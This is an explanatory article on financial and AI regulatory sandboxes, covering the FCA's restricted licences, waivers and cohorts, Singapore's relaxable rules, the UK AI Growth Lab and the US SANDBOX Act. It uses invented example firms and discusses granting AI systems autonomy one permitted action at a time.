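# Regulatory sandboxes as limited trial permission before full authorization, and their use for granting AI systems autonomy in steps

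## What a regulatory sandbox is and what problem it was meant to solve

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a regulator lets selected firms try a new product under supervision, within set limits and for a set time, before the firm or the product has the approval it would ordinarily need. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how banks, insurers and advisers treat their customers, opened the first in 2016. Financial regulators in dozens of countries followed, and the idea has since spread to other fields, including AI. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up a sandbox for AI systems. Programmers use the same word for a sealed-off space where untrusted code can run without doing damage, but a regulatory sandbox usually involves real customers who can lose money.

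### Permission before evidence

In a few trades, including British finance, the law bars everyone except approved firms. Section 19 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, *The general prohibition*, bars anyone from carrying on a regulated activity in the UK, such as giving investment advice, unless they are authorized or exempt. Breaking this ban is a crime with a maximum penalty of two years in prison and an unlimited fine, according to the FCA's guidance page *PERG 8.23 Regulated activities*.

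Requiring authorization before a firm can serve customers works well enough for a familiar kind of product, because the regulator has seen hundreds like it. To judge a new kind of product, the regulator wants to know how customers use it and how it fails. Much of that becomes clear only when real customers use the product, but the firm can't lawfully serve them until the regulator has judged it.

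Medicine has a stricter version of the same circular problem, because a company may not sell an unproven drug, and the proof has to come from patients. Clinical trials solve this by letting companies test a drug on patients before they may sell it. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, credits the idea of the regulatory sandbox to Sir Mark Walport, who modelled it on drug trials while he was the UK government's chief scientific adviser.

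The circularity is less strict in finance. The complaint in the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), the feasibility study behind the scheme, is mostly that a new firm had to pay for an application and have it approved before it could find out whether anyone wanted the product or whether the product carried serious risks. Firms that already held a licence could test, but they didn't know how the FCA would react to something unfamiliar and feared enforcement later. Ferguson (2016), presenting the plan for the FCA, treated these as two separate barriers and matched each with its own remedy.

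The FCA cited estimates that regulatory uncertainty can lengthen the time to market by about a third, at a cost of some 8% of a product's lifetime revenue, and can lower a firm's valuation by about 15%. Those estimates come from research on medical technology and biopharmaceuticals, so they make the problem plausible in finance but don't measure its size there. The FCA's *What we’re learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026) reports that around 70% of sandbox applications come from firms no more than two years old. This is consistent with the diagnosis, since such firms face the cost of authorization before they have much revenue.

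### From Project Innovate to 263 sandboxes

The FCA started Project Innovate, a programme to help firms with new financial products, in October 2014. The Government Office for Science then recommended looking into a sandbox, and the Treasury asked the FCA whether one was feasible. In November 2015 the FCA answered that it was. The sandbox's main tool for newcomers was a restricted authorization, a licence that covered only the test.

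Sources differ slightly on the opening date. *FCA’s regulatory sandbox opens to applications* (2016), a notice on the law blog Regulation Tomorrow, dates the announcement to 9 May 2016, while the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) says the scheme took effect in June. Firms had until 8 July to apply. The FCA's *Financial Conduct Authority unveils successful sandbox firms* (2016) reports that 69 firms applied and the FCA accepted 24, of which 18 were nearly ready to test and six moved to the next round. The 18 included HSBC and Lloyds as well as start-ups using blockchain to send money abroad.

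Christopher Woolard, then an FCA executive director, called the sandbox a worldwide first for regulators. That seems fair for the sandbox as a whole, though some of its parts were older. The FCA modelled its restricted authorization on a process it already used for new banks, and a US consumer agency was already working on letters in which it would promise not to take action over a firm's test.

Regulatory sandboxes spread quickly. Of the financial-technology sandboxes counted in the World Bank's *Key Data from Regulatory Sandboxes across the Globe* (2020), regulators had created 56% in 2018 and 2019, and 70% were in emerging and developing economies. Ahern found financial-technology sandboxes running in 19 of the 27 EU countries in 2024. They still follow no common pattern. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes a European Commission proposal of 9 September 2026 for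 shared, non-binding principles.

The Datasphere Initiative, a think tank that keeps a database of regulatory sandboxes, published the most recent worldwide count in *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026). As of 2 July 2026, it listed 263 sandboxes in 93 countries. Ninety of them, in 39 countries, involve AI.

These totals are broad because the Datasphere Initiative counts any controlled environment for structured experiments, including schemes that don't call themselves sandboxes. The oldest of its AI sandboxes is precisionFDA, a cloud computing platform that the US Food and Drug Administration launched in 2015, a year before the supposed first sandbox in the world. Of the 90 AI schemes, it classes 49 as regulatory and 23 as operational, meaning that they provide data, software or computing power for tests. The other 18 mix the two. Even a "regulatory" scheme may offer only a dialogue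 with officials. Some entries may not be running. Of the 54 Asian sandboxes in the Datasphere Initiative's *Exploring the Sandbox Landscape in Asia*, 19 had only been announced as of October 2025. So well under 263 schemes currently let a firm do something on trial that the law would otherwise forbid, but the published categories don't give the exact number.

### Six parts, and one small firm

The OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025), a manual for regulators, defines a sandbox as a controlled environment in which businesses test new products with real consumers under relaxed rules. It specifies that a sandbox is temporary and still regulated, and that it doesn't guarantee approval. A working sandbox has six parts: a permitted activity, a set of admitted firms, exposure limits, a time limit, supervision and an exit.

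Pennyworth is an invented firm of four people in Leeds who have written software that asks savers twenty questions and then recommends a mix of investment funds, a service known as robo-advice. The firm's numbers are also invented, but the arrangements follow the FCA's early practice fairly closely.

Pennyworth first needs permission to give advice, because advising people on investments without authorization is a crime. The regulator grants it a restricted licence. Pennyworth may recommend funds from a short list, but it may not advise on pensions or hold customers' money.

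Only Pennyworth has that permission, because it applied and the regulator admitted it. A rival with identical software is still under the general ban. The regulator takes firms in cohorts, groups that enter together and run on the same timetable. To be admitted, Pennyworth had to show that its product was new, that the product could benefit consumers and that testing it required a sandbox.

Pennyworth may take on up to 300 customers, each investing no more than £5,000. These exposure limits cap the total investment at £1.5 million, so before the first customer signs up, the regulator knows the most that customers could lose by following the advice. Real FCA licences also restricted each firm to the volumes in its test plan. As a further safeguard, a qualified human adviser reads every recommendation before any trade goes through. The FCA outlined this arrangement in 2015 as its first example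 of how a sandbox could be used.

The trial lasts six months, the length of the FCA's early test periods. Other regulators' trials range from eight to ten weeks up to several years, according to the OECD. Less mature technologies, such as self-driving vehicles, get the longer trials.

A case officer at the regulator helps design the six-month test and sees its results as they come in. Suppose the human adviser overrules 40 of the first 200 recommendations, mostly for customers close to retirement. Pennyworth finds the faulty rule and rewrites it, and the adviser overrules nine of the next 200. Without the supervised trial, neither Pennyworth nor the regulator would have had this evidence. CMS Law-Now's *FCA regulatory sandbox lessons learned from the first year in operation*, a law firm's summary, describes similar real cases in which advisers checked automated advice and firms amended their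 algorithms in response.

When the trial ends, Pennyworth writes a final report and the regulator reviews it. If the firm can now meet the full requirements, it may apply to have the restrictions lifted. If it can't, or if too few people want the product, it follows an exit plan agreed at the start and winds down without stranding its customers. One firm in the FCA's first year used its plan because it had too few customers. In the OECD manual, a successful test is one that ran as planned, and the regulator may still refuse to let the product onto the market.

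### Four things that resemble a sandbox

A scheme that lacks one or more of the six parts usually matches an existing kind of scheme that has another name or, confusingly, is also called a regulatory sandbox.

An innovation office tells a firm how the rules apply to its product but gives it no new legal permissions. Project Innovate began with such an office, and the FCA reported that it helped more than 175 businesses in its first year, far more than any sandbox cohort has included. Ahern, drawing on World Bank work, notes that sandboxes take a great deal of staff time for a few selected firms, while advice can reach many more small firms sooner.

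In 2015 the FCA proposed that industry build a "virtual sandbox", a test environment that uses synthetic or historical data, and pointed out that no consumer could be harmed in it. Firms don't need a licence to run software on made-up customers. But made-up customers don't panic when the market falls or misread a question, so firms still need a way to test with real customers before full authorization. The word "sandbox" causes confusion because the FCA now also runs a "Supercharged Sandbox" for AI testing. Investment Week's *Anthropic joins forces with FCA on Supercharged Sandbox to expand AI testing* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic agreed to give participating firms access to its Claude platform, which is not the same as a temporary licence.

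A permanent exemption for small firms lacks a sandbox's time limit and exit. British payments law, for instance, already had a lighter registration regime for small payment institutions when the FCA designed its sandbox. Any firm can use such a regime for as long as it meets the conditions, and no one has to learn anything from the experience. The FCA considered exempting sandbox firms from authorization altogether, but EU law was an obstacle. The FCA also saw other drawbacks, since its regular powers would not apply to exempt firms and some firms might use the exemption to hide unauthorized business.

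An ordinary pilot needs no legal permission. A music service that shows a new menu to 2% of its listeners has limited its exposure and probably set an end date, but no law forbade the menu. The distinction between a pilot and a sandbox test is less clear for firms that already hold a licence, such as HSBC, which tested a budgeting app in the FCA's first cohort. Such a firm mainly gets assurance about how the regulator will treat the test, which is still regulatory relief, but weaker than what a start-up gets.

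### Autonomy as a set of permitted actions

During Pennyworth's trial, a person spent six months checking each of the software's decisions before it took effect, and then somebody had to decide whether the checking could stop. Little of this is specific to finance, and more and more firms face that decision. AI was involved in 37% of the latest applications to the FCA innovation services, up from 31% in 2025.

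From here on, an AI system's autonomy means the set of actions it may take without a person approving each one first. It depends on permission, not ability. Placing an order takes only a few lines of code, so Pennyworth's software could have done it on its first day, but it was allowed only to ask questions and draft recommendations. If the regulator and the firm later let it place orders under £1,000 without an adviser overseeing them, its autonomy grows by that one kind of action.

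If autonomy is treated as a set of permitted actions rather than a level on a scale, one grant of autonomy is larger than another only when it includes everything in the other and something more. A system that may place small orders but may not write to customers is neither more nor less autonomous than one with the opposite permissions. An instruction to give a system "a little more autonomy" is therefore incomplete until someone names the action to add.

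The early robo-advice trials include a real example of such a step. One firm in the CMS Law-Now summary was automating the whole advice process. Its customers received their reports automatically, with a warning not to act on them until a second notice confirmed that the advice was suitable. The software was now permitted to send reports, but still not to clear customers to act on them.

The six parts of a sandbox might govern how that set of actions grows for AI systems in general. The system's operator would name the new actions, and an authority would admit the system to a trial of them, cap the harm, set an end date, watch the results, and then keep the actions in the set or remove them. But Pennyworth's trial led towards a full authorization whose requirements existed before Pennyworth did. No such authorization exists for many of the things an AI system might do unsupervised, so it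 is less clear what the system would be on trial for.

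## What the trial permission relaxes and what it leaves in force

The FCA warns applicants that its sandbox is not an exemption from regulation. This is much narrower than what Professional Adviser, a trade magazine for British financial advisers, described shortly before the sandbox opened. The magazine called it a safe haven where firms could try ideas on consumers without fear that the regulator would later pursue them for any harm.

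The term "regulatory sandbox" covers two different arrangements. One suspends rules temporarily, while the other keeps them in force and helps a firm comply. The difference matters most when a trial goes wrong and a customer wants their money back.

### The FCA's four tools

The FCA has four tools that have some legal force. According to its *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, the FCA accepts a firm before agreeing with it which tool the test needs.

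Start-ups nearly always need a restricted authorization, which is a real but narrow licence. A firm must apply for it and meet requirements that the FCA scales to suit the test. The authorization would allow Pennyworth, the invented robo-advice firm from Leeds, to give advice, but it relaxes little about how the firm does so. Pennyworth must follow the FCA's rulebook, which means giving suitable advice and handling complaints properly, as a high-street bank must. If its software went beyond the agreed test, the FCA could fine the firm.

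Under section 138A of the Financial Services and Markets Act, the FCA may waive or modify one of its own rules for a particular firm. It must be satisfied that complying with the rule would be unduly burdensome for that firm or would not achieve the rule's purpose, and that the change would not damage the FCA's objectives, which include protecting consumers. For example, if a rule required every adviser to send a long written report before a trade, the FCA could let Pennyworth show the same information on a series of phone screens.

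The FCA could not excuse Pennyworth from data protection law or from the criminal ban on unauthorized business, because it did not make those laws and has no power to waive national or international law. When the sandbox opened, this limit also restricted which of its own rules the FCA could waive, since many of its rules on investment business put EU directives into effect.

Individual guidance doesn't change a rule but explains how the FCA would interpret it for one firm's test. Under the FCA's handbook, the regulator treats a firm that follows its written individual guidance as having complied with the rule. Courts can still disagree, and guidance can't take away a customer's rights. The FCA also offers a weaker "informal steer" for ideas at an early stage. The firm relies on it at its own risk, senior managers may never have considered it, and the FCA may change its view.

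The FCA can use the last tool, a letter promising no enforcement action, when it can't issue guidance or a waiver but thinks the test justifies some reassurance. The promise lasts only as long as the test and covers only the FCA's own disciplinary action. It doesn't limit what the firm owes its customers. It also can't replace a licence, because operating without a required licence is a criminal offence and the letter doesn't change that.

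### Who pays if Pennyworth gets it wrong

Suppose a 63-year-old customer invests £5,000 on the software's recommendation and loses £1,500. If the recommendation was suitable and the market fell, the customer bears the loss, as with any adviser. If it was unsuitable, Pennyworth owes compensation. The customer can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms at no charge to the consumer. If Pennyworth has gone bust, the customer can usually claim from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which is funded by other authorized firms. Companies that had no part in the trial, perhaps including Pennyworth's rivals, then pay part of the cost of its failure.

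The customer has these protections because Pennyworth holds a licence, but the other tools can affect them. Section 138D of the same Act lets private individuals sue an authorized firm for losses caused by a breach of most FCA rules. If the FCA has waived the rule, there is no breach and the customer cannot sue under that section. If the FCA has only promised by letter not to enforce the rule, Pennyworth still breaches it and the customer can still sue. The statutory test makes the FCA unlikely to waive a rule central to consumer protection, but the FCA must still consider customers' right to sue when it decides whether a waiver can stay unpublished.

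An appendix to the FCA's 2015 study described approaches to protecting sandbox customers. Under the lightest, borrowed from clinical trials, customers would give informed consent after being told about the risks and any compensation on offer. The heaviest would have made firms cover every loss, including investment losses, and prove they had the capital to do so. The approaches in between would have given customers the same rights as customers of any authorized firm, or protections agreed for each test.

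Compensating savers in full would spoil some experiments. A saver who can't lose money has little reason to read the risk warning, and the experiment may be meant to test whether savers understand that warning.

That objection doesn't apply when customers can't influence the loss. Several firms in the first two cohorts sent money abroad by converting it into a digital currency and back again. In many of these tests, the FCA made the firm guarantee a full refund if the money went missing. A sender can't cause a transfer to go missing by failing to read the terms carefully, so the guarantee made the firm bear the loss without compromising the experiment.

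### Singapore's two lists

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, was more open about suspending rules. When it launched its sandbox in November 2016, its deputy managing director, Jacqueline Loh, said in the official announcement that regulatory requirements "will be relaxed" so that firms could experiment within boundaries (MDDI, *MAS Issues "Regulatory Sandbox" Guidelines for FinTech Experiments*). An annex to MAS's *FinTech Regulatory Sandbox Guidelines* (2016) lists examples of requirements that MAS might relax and of others that it would keep.

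Bird & Bird's *Monetary Authority of Singapore issues FinTech regulatory sandbox guidelines*, a law firm's summary, lists requirements that MAS could relax, including minimum capital and liquid assets, board composition, managers' experience and the guidelines on technology risk. MAS would keep the rules on customer confidentiality, the honesty of the people in charge and the handling of customers' money. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Singapore FinTech regulatory sandbox open for applications*, another law firm's note, includes the rules against money laundering among those that stay in force.

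Neither list is complete or binding. MAS decides case by case what to relax, and Freshfields' *MAS finalised regulatory sandbox guidelines* reports that MAS moved its outsourcing guidelines into the relaxable group after firms asked it to. The relief ends with the trial, and the Asia Law Network explains that a firm that wants to carry on afterwards has to comply with the law in full. In 2019 MAS added a faster route, Sandbox Express, with preset conditions. Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority of Singapore Enhances FinTech Regulatory Sandbox with Sandbox Plus* contrasts this with the original sandbox, which MAS tailored to each firm.

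A sandbox can reasonably relax rules about track records and boards, because regulators use them to guess whether a firm will do a good job, and a trial gives more direct evidence. The rules against stealing customers' money or leaking their data stay in force because they protect people from harms that no trial needs to include.

Capital fits this logic less well. A firm's capital is partly a sign of soundness, but it is also the money the firm uses to pay what it owes customers. Suppose Pennyworth ran its trial under relief of this kind, with the full £1.5 million invested, and a faulty question cost its customers £150,000. If Pennyworth had £200,000 of its own, it could repay them in full. If the regulator had let it start with £50,000, the customers would get back a third of their losses and bear the other £100,000 themselves, unless insurance or a compensation scheme covered the gap.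 The relief would then have moved most of the loss onto customers, even though no rule about how to treat them had changed.

Relaxing capital rules can be reasonable, because regulators set those rules for firms that can grow without limit, and a firm with 300 customers can't owe very much. But the regulator should work out the largest plausible claim before it reduces the capital that would pay for it. The FCA sometimes required extra capital for a sandbox test.

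### Testing the product or testing the rule

Under Britain's scheme, the regulator mostly supervises firms as they comply with existing rules and occasionally grants a waiver, whereas Singapore's scheme offers to suspend requirements. Many schemes fall between the two. The EU AI Act, for instance, spares participants from administrative fines if they follow the agreed plan in good faith but leaves them liable for damage to others. Utah sets out regulatory relief in an agreement with each company.

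The choice affects what regulators can learn from a trial as well as who pays. When a firm complies with every rule, the trial produces evidence about whether the product can meet the rules. It provides little evidence about whether the rules are any good, because nobody has seen what happens without them. Suspending a rule provides that evidence but exposes somebody to the harm the rule was supposed to prevent.

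Pennyworth's human adviser overruled nine of the last 200 recommendations, which gives a fair idea of how often the software and a professional disagree. But no customer acted on those nine, so the trial can't show whether they would have cost customers their savings or the adviser was too strict. If the law requires a qualified person to approve each recommendation, only a trial that lifts this requirement for at least some recommendations would show how the software's mistakes turn out and whether customers catch any of them.

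For AI systems, regulatory relief can directly increase autonomy. If a rule requires a person to approve an action, suspending that rule lets the system take the action alone. Supervised compliance can't do this, but it can produce the evidence that would make a regulator willing to try suspending the rule. If no rule requires a person's approval, the regulator has no such requirement to relax.

### The UK's AI Growth Lab

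In October 2025 the British government proposed an AI Growth Lab that would relax some regulatory requirements. *AI Growth Lab*, the law firm Hogan Lovells's account of the proposal, describes a sandbox for the whole economy that would make targeted changes to regulations, so that a company facing several regulators would not have to negotiate with each one separately.

As with the FCA's waivers, the difficulty is that a regulator can't set aside an Act of Parliament. Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Lab* (2026) reproduces a House of Lords exchange from 26 March 2026 in which Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, welcomed the lab but pointed out that it would need primary legislation. He asked for a single AI bill covering every sector instead of a series of small ones.

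The government chose a bill about sandboxes in general, the Regulating for Growth Bill, which it announced in May 2026. The bill would let businesses in many sectors run live trials under relaxed rules. Some requirements could be removed permanently if the trials succeeded, according to *King's Speech*, a news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Privacy Laws & Business' *New regulatory sandbox powers* quotes the government's argument that existing frameworks slow AI innovation and that schemes in Singapore and Canada have raised investors' confidence and brought products to market sooner. On 7 September the Chancellor, John Healey, promised that the powers would be ready to use in 2027. HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) lists delivery robots, new medical treatments and autonomous ships among the possible uses.

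The government has opened a lab that needs no new law and so doesn't relax any. The official guidance, *Advisory AI Growth Lab* (2026), describes a sandbox that helps firms navigate existing regulation, starting with legal services. Four regulators take part, including the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which oversees most law firms in England and Wales, and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. According to a separate entry on the government's grants website, *AI Growth Lab*, participants don't get money, approval, an endorsement, a safe harbour or a letter of comfort. Of the tools in the FCA's scheme, the lab offers discussion with regulators and perhaps some guidance, but not the licence, the waiver or the promise not to enforce rules.

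If an AI tool drafts a bad contract and a client loses money, the client still has the same claim against the law firm, and the firm can't use the lab as an excuse. The drawback is that a firm blocked by an actual rule will learn exactly which rule it is but still be unable to launch. The government's launch announcement, *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*, says the regulators have also agreed to look for unintended barriers in their own rules, so some of what the firm learns may help later applicants.

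Applications closed on 27 September, and the scheme runs until 30 July 2027. In November the Ministry of Justice promised the first results within weeks, according to *Юрфірмам допоможуть перейти на штучний інтелект за державні кошти у Британії* (2026), a report in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес.

### The SANDBOX Act

The American proposal, the SANDBOX Act, goes much further. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced it in September 2025. As introduced, it would let a company that develops or uses AI ask for a waiver or modification of federal regulations that hinder it. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it up to four times, for a total of ten years.

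The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, would run the programme. It would pass each application to the agency responsible for the rule. If the agency missed its deadline, the office would presume the agency had no objection. A company could appeal a refusal to the office's director.

Cruz argued that rules written before modern AI keep useful products off the market, and that the United States risks losing its lead to China if developers can't test those products. Applicants would have to explain how they would deal with risks to health, safety and consumers.

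The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, attacked the bill on 22 September 2026. Its critique, *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, by Nicole Alvarez and Adam Conner, contends that the bill uses innovation as a pretext and would create an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation. When Cruz introduced the bill, he had rejected that kind of charge, saying that a sandbox was not a free pass and that companies would still have to follow the same laws as everyone else.

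Cruz's reply is only partly right. A company with a waiver would remain subject to every law the waiver didn't mention, but the purpose of a waiver is to free it from a rule that still applies to its competitors. "Unprecedented" also needs some qualification, because federal agencies already waive rules. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, normally limits a remote pilot to one small drone at a time, but it can lift that limit for an operator with a good safety case.

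The critics' objection about who decides is stronger. The FCA and MAS waive rules that they wrote, and they deal with the consequences. Under Cruz's bill, an agency that wrote a rule and handles the accidents could be overruled by an office that does neither, and an overworked agency could lose the argument because it answered late. Ten years is also a long time for an experiment. Pennyworth's trial lasted six months. After a decade under a waiver, a company would have built its whole business around the absence of the rule.

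Waiving a federal drone rule, like waiving an FCA rule, removes one convenient route to compensation for people who suffer a loss but leaves some others open. Suppose a delivery company obtained a waiver that let an AI system fly 50 drones with one person watching, and a drone smashed a parked car. The owner could probably still sue for negligence under state law, since waiving a federal regulation doesn't by itself abolish such claims. But the owner could no longer argue that the company was careless because it broke the one-drone rule.

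A narrower proposal, the "AI Innovation Labs" provision in section 10509 of a financial bill called the CLARITY Act, has drawn similar opposition. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Coalition Urges Senate Not to Let Companies Waive Financial Regulations for AI* describes a September 2026 letter against it. The signatories included the American Civil Liberties Union and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

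The political timing now favours the opponents. Any bill pending when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections and are preparing bills that would require independent testing of advanced AI systems, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), relaying a Reuters report.

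## Who is admitted, and what a cohort can teach

Only the firms a sandbox admits can use the relief it offers. In the year to March 2026, the FCA received 142 applications and accepted 14. Its choice of firms also limited what it could learn, because it sees only their trials.

### Five criteria and two firms

The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* lists five criteria, all of which a firm must meet: being in scope, genuine innovation, consumer benefit, readiness and need for support.

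Pennyworth, the invented robo-advice firm, would probably have met the FCA's sandbox criteria in 2016. It is in scope because investment advice is a regulated activity and its savers live in the UK. The FCA looks for few or no comparable products on the market as a sign of innovation, and it still called robo-advice an emerging area in 2017. The benefit is advice that someone with £5,000 can afford, and the human adviser deals with the main risk, unsuitable recommendations. Pennyworth is ready because it has working software, a test plan with numbers in it and a way to compensate customers. It needs the sandbox because full authorization would cost too much for a six-month test, and because it has to test the twenty questions on real savers to learn whether they understand them.

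Brightpurse, a second invented firm, applies in 2026 with an app that shows a customer's bank accounts on one screen and sorts the spending into categories. The firm is in scope and very ready, with an experienced compliance director and a tidy test plan. The product is sound, but plenty of apps already do this, so it fails on innovation. It also fails on need, because existing rules clearly cover such apps and the compliance director can get the firm registered by the ordinary route. The FCA's *Innovation Insights* includes personal finance tools that mirror mature products among the ideas the regulator often rejects.

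The innovation criterion gets harder to meet as products become ordinary, so Brightpurse might have been admitted a few years earlier. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox accepted firms* includes Bud, admitted before 2021, whose app let users manage their financial products on a single dashboard. Count Finance, which the FCA accepted more recently, offers fully automated advice. Pennyworth might therefore need a more ambitious test today.

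The criteria of readiness and need for support conflict. A firm has a stronger case if it has researched the rules and can afford the test, but a weaker one if it has a large compliance staff. The ideal applicant knows enough about regulation to identify exactly what it can't work out alone, which is difficult for a very small firm. Finextra's *Want to join the FCA sandbox?* reports that many participants in a survey by Deloitte and the trade body Innovate Finance had trouble getting in and then finding willing customers. The advice in the article's full headline is to hire a legal and compliance team before applying.

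### How many get in

Over the first two cohorts, the FCA received 146 applications and accepted 50 firms. It reported that 41 of these had tested or were testing by October 2017. The other nine couldn't test, for reasons that included failing to sign up a partner they needed. The FCA (2026) released figures for later years in response to a freedom of information request.

| Period | Applications | Accepted | Share accepted |
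|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort 1 (2016) | 69 | 24 | 35% |
| Cohort 2 (2017) | 77 | 31 | 40% |
| Cohorts 3 to 7 (2017 to 2021) | 355 | 111 | 31% |
| After the last cohort, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
| April 2023 to March 2024 | 43 | 4 | 9% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

The newer counts are higher than the older ones. The table has 55 acceptances for the first two cohorts, while the FCA's report at the time had 50. For the first four cohorts, which drew 276 applications, the newer figures add up to 102 acceptances, while FF News reported 89. Firms that moved from one cohort to the next, as six did in 2016, may appear twice. The figure of two acceptances from 77 applications is probably too low, because the FCA's public list includes a firm only once it starts testing, and the FCA worked out some of these figures from published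 totals.

The latest drop in the acceptance rate is easier to trust. Applications nearly trebled in a year, from 52 to 142, while the FCA accepted two fewer firms. In *Theme 4*, a page of performance figures, the FCA attributes the low rate to the extra volume and to firms using other kinds of support. The most common reasons for refusal were a lack of need for support (59%) and a lack of genuine innovation (58%), so some applicants failed on both. This suggests that many of the additional applicants were weak candidates. The number of places probably matters too, since the number of good candidates is unlikely to have stayed at around 15 as applications rose so much.

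### Why the cohorts ended, and why they are coming back

At first the FCA ran two test periods a year, and firms could apply only in the window before each one. On 2 August 2021 it began taking applications all year (Weatherill and Lovegrove, 2021, *FCA regulatory sandbox*), as the Kalifa Review of British financial technology had recommended. The FCA said firms could now test at the right point in their development (statement reproduced in Neopay's *FCA opens sandbox for year-round applications*). If Pennyworth had finished its software in August 2016, a month after the first window closed, it would have had to pay four salaries while it waited for the next round.

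Firms that enter a sandbox one at a time test different things under different market conditions, which makes their results hard to compare. In November 2025 the FCA brought back the cohort model for stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value against a currency such as the pound. The FCA says it received 20 applications and chose four firms, including the payments company Revolut, to test their services against rules it had proposed but not yet made. It now plans more cohorts because, it says, they help to build "comparable evidence" on how policy proposals work in practice. The general sandbox stays open all year.

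### What a group of firms can show

One purpose of a cohort is to ration staff time. Each firm takes up the time of a case officer and specialists from elsewhere in the FCA, and a fixed intake lets the regulator match the number of firms to its available staff.

A cohort also lets the regulator distinguish one firm's problems from those that all the firms share. One firm that used a digital currency to send money abroad converted pounds to South African rand in under an hour, at rates 5% to 50% better than the best alternative. But the FCA saw the same obstacles across all the tests of such transfers: uncertain transfer times, unstable currency values, fees and a shortage of exchanges. It could not have known from a single trial whether the problems came from the firm or the technology.

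Bank accounts are an even better example. Some sandbox firms could not test as planned because banks refused to serve them. Bad paperwork might explain one start-up's refusal, but the FCA saw refusals across a number of firms, especially those using blockchain-type technology, and found what looked like blanket policies and inconsistent decisions within individual banks. No firm had set out to test access to banking. The FCA published the finding, so firms outside the sandbox could learn from it too.

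But the FCA picks firms that look promising rather than a random sample, which skews any later comparison with the firms it refused. Suppose 90 firms apply, of which 30 are well run. Whatever the FCA does, 24 of the well-run firms (80%) and 24 of the other 60 (40%) will still be trading after three years. If the FCA admits exactly the 30 well-run firms, admitted firms will survive at twice the rate of refused ones even though the sandbox has done nothing for them.

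The regulator could solve this selection problem by drawing lots. It would identify the applicants that met all five criteria, choose among them at random if there were too many, and follow both the firms it admitted and those that lost the draw. Firms would hate this, and with about 14 admitted a year, it would take a long time to detect anything but a large effect.

One early trial did have a control group. A large firm and a small technology company offered customers a savings tool, and over the test period its users saved at a significantly higher rate than comparable customers without it. This is evidence about the tool, but measuring what the sandbox contributed would require comparing the firms with similar ones that launched such a tool without the FCA's help.

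### The objection that admission is a privilege

When the FCA admits one firm to its sandbox and rejects a rival with identical software, it gives the first firm an advantage, although it is supposed to treat competitors alike. The admitted firm gets a case officer and a place on the public list, and the rival gets neither. The advantage can be commercial as well as legal. FF News reported that some firms in the Deloitte survey called admission a "badge of honour", and that participants believed it raised their credibility with customers and investors. The FCA gives no detailed feedback to applicants that fail its first assessment, and they can't appeal.

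The FCA can reply that admitted firms must follow the same rules as their rivals. It also accepts applications all year from firms of every size, publishes its criteria, and tells firms not to apply just to get an endorsement. The need criterion favours firms without other help. Already having a dedicated supervisor at the FCA, as big banks do, counts against an applicant, so for a firm like Pennyworth the sandbox makes up for a disadvantage.

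The claim that acceptance isn't an endorsement is the least convincing of these. On its page for the stablecoin cohort, the FCA lists "visibility" among the benefits of taking part and puts this disclaimer in brackets, where an investor may well miss it.

The same list includes a chance for firms to influence policy, which is perhaps the larger privilege. Four stablecoin companies are producing evidence about rules that all their competitors will have to follow. Competitors can answer public consultations, but they won't have trial results to cite. The regulator can best remedy this by publishing what the trials found, including the failures, in enough detail for an outsider to dispute it. Australia mostly avoids choosing among firms by opening its scheme to any that meet set conditions.

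The argument about helping small firms is also weaker for the FCA's AI programmes. Scottish Widows, an insurer owned by Lloyds Banking Group, has had a place in both cohorts of AI Live Testing and in the second cohort of the Supercharged Sandbox. It may have deserved all three places, but it already has plenty of other ways to reach its regulator.

### Which British AI programmes expose real people

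Firms in the Supercharged Sandbox develop AI products without exposing real customers. They work in a secure cloud environment with powerful chips and with synthetic and curated data, according to the FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox*. The FCA chose 22 of 132 applicants for the first cohort (23 according to *Theme 4*) and 21 of 199 for the second, which runs from 13 July to 31 December 2026. Participants' projects include fraud detection and payments made by AI agents. Taking part brings no approval or authorization, but the FCA asks applicants whether they have a credible path to further development, adoption or a live trial afterwards.

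AI Live Testing does expose real customers. Under the FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference*, a firm first reviews its system and the main risks with the FCA and Advai, a London company that tests AI systems. They then examine how the firm plans to test and monitor the system. Finally, the firm runs it in the live market and measures it against the risks and metrics identified earlier. The FCA can offer guidance or waive one of its rules, but it expects firms to already hold any licence they need, so the programme is of little use to an unlicensed start-up like Pennyworth. The FCA also did not design the programme to approve or certify AI systems.

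The first cohort of AI Live Testing had seven firms, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander. Eight more, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, began testing in April (FCA, 2026). Some of their systems serve other businesses, so not every test reaches ordinary consumers. The selection panel wants each cohort to be broadly representative of financial markets, with both small and large firms. This is better than taking the most eager applicants, but the panel can still choose only among volunteers. The FCA had planned to publish its evaluation at the end of 2026, but *FS25/5* (FCA, 2025) now gives the first quarter of 2027.

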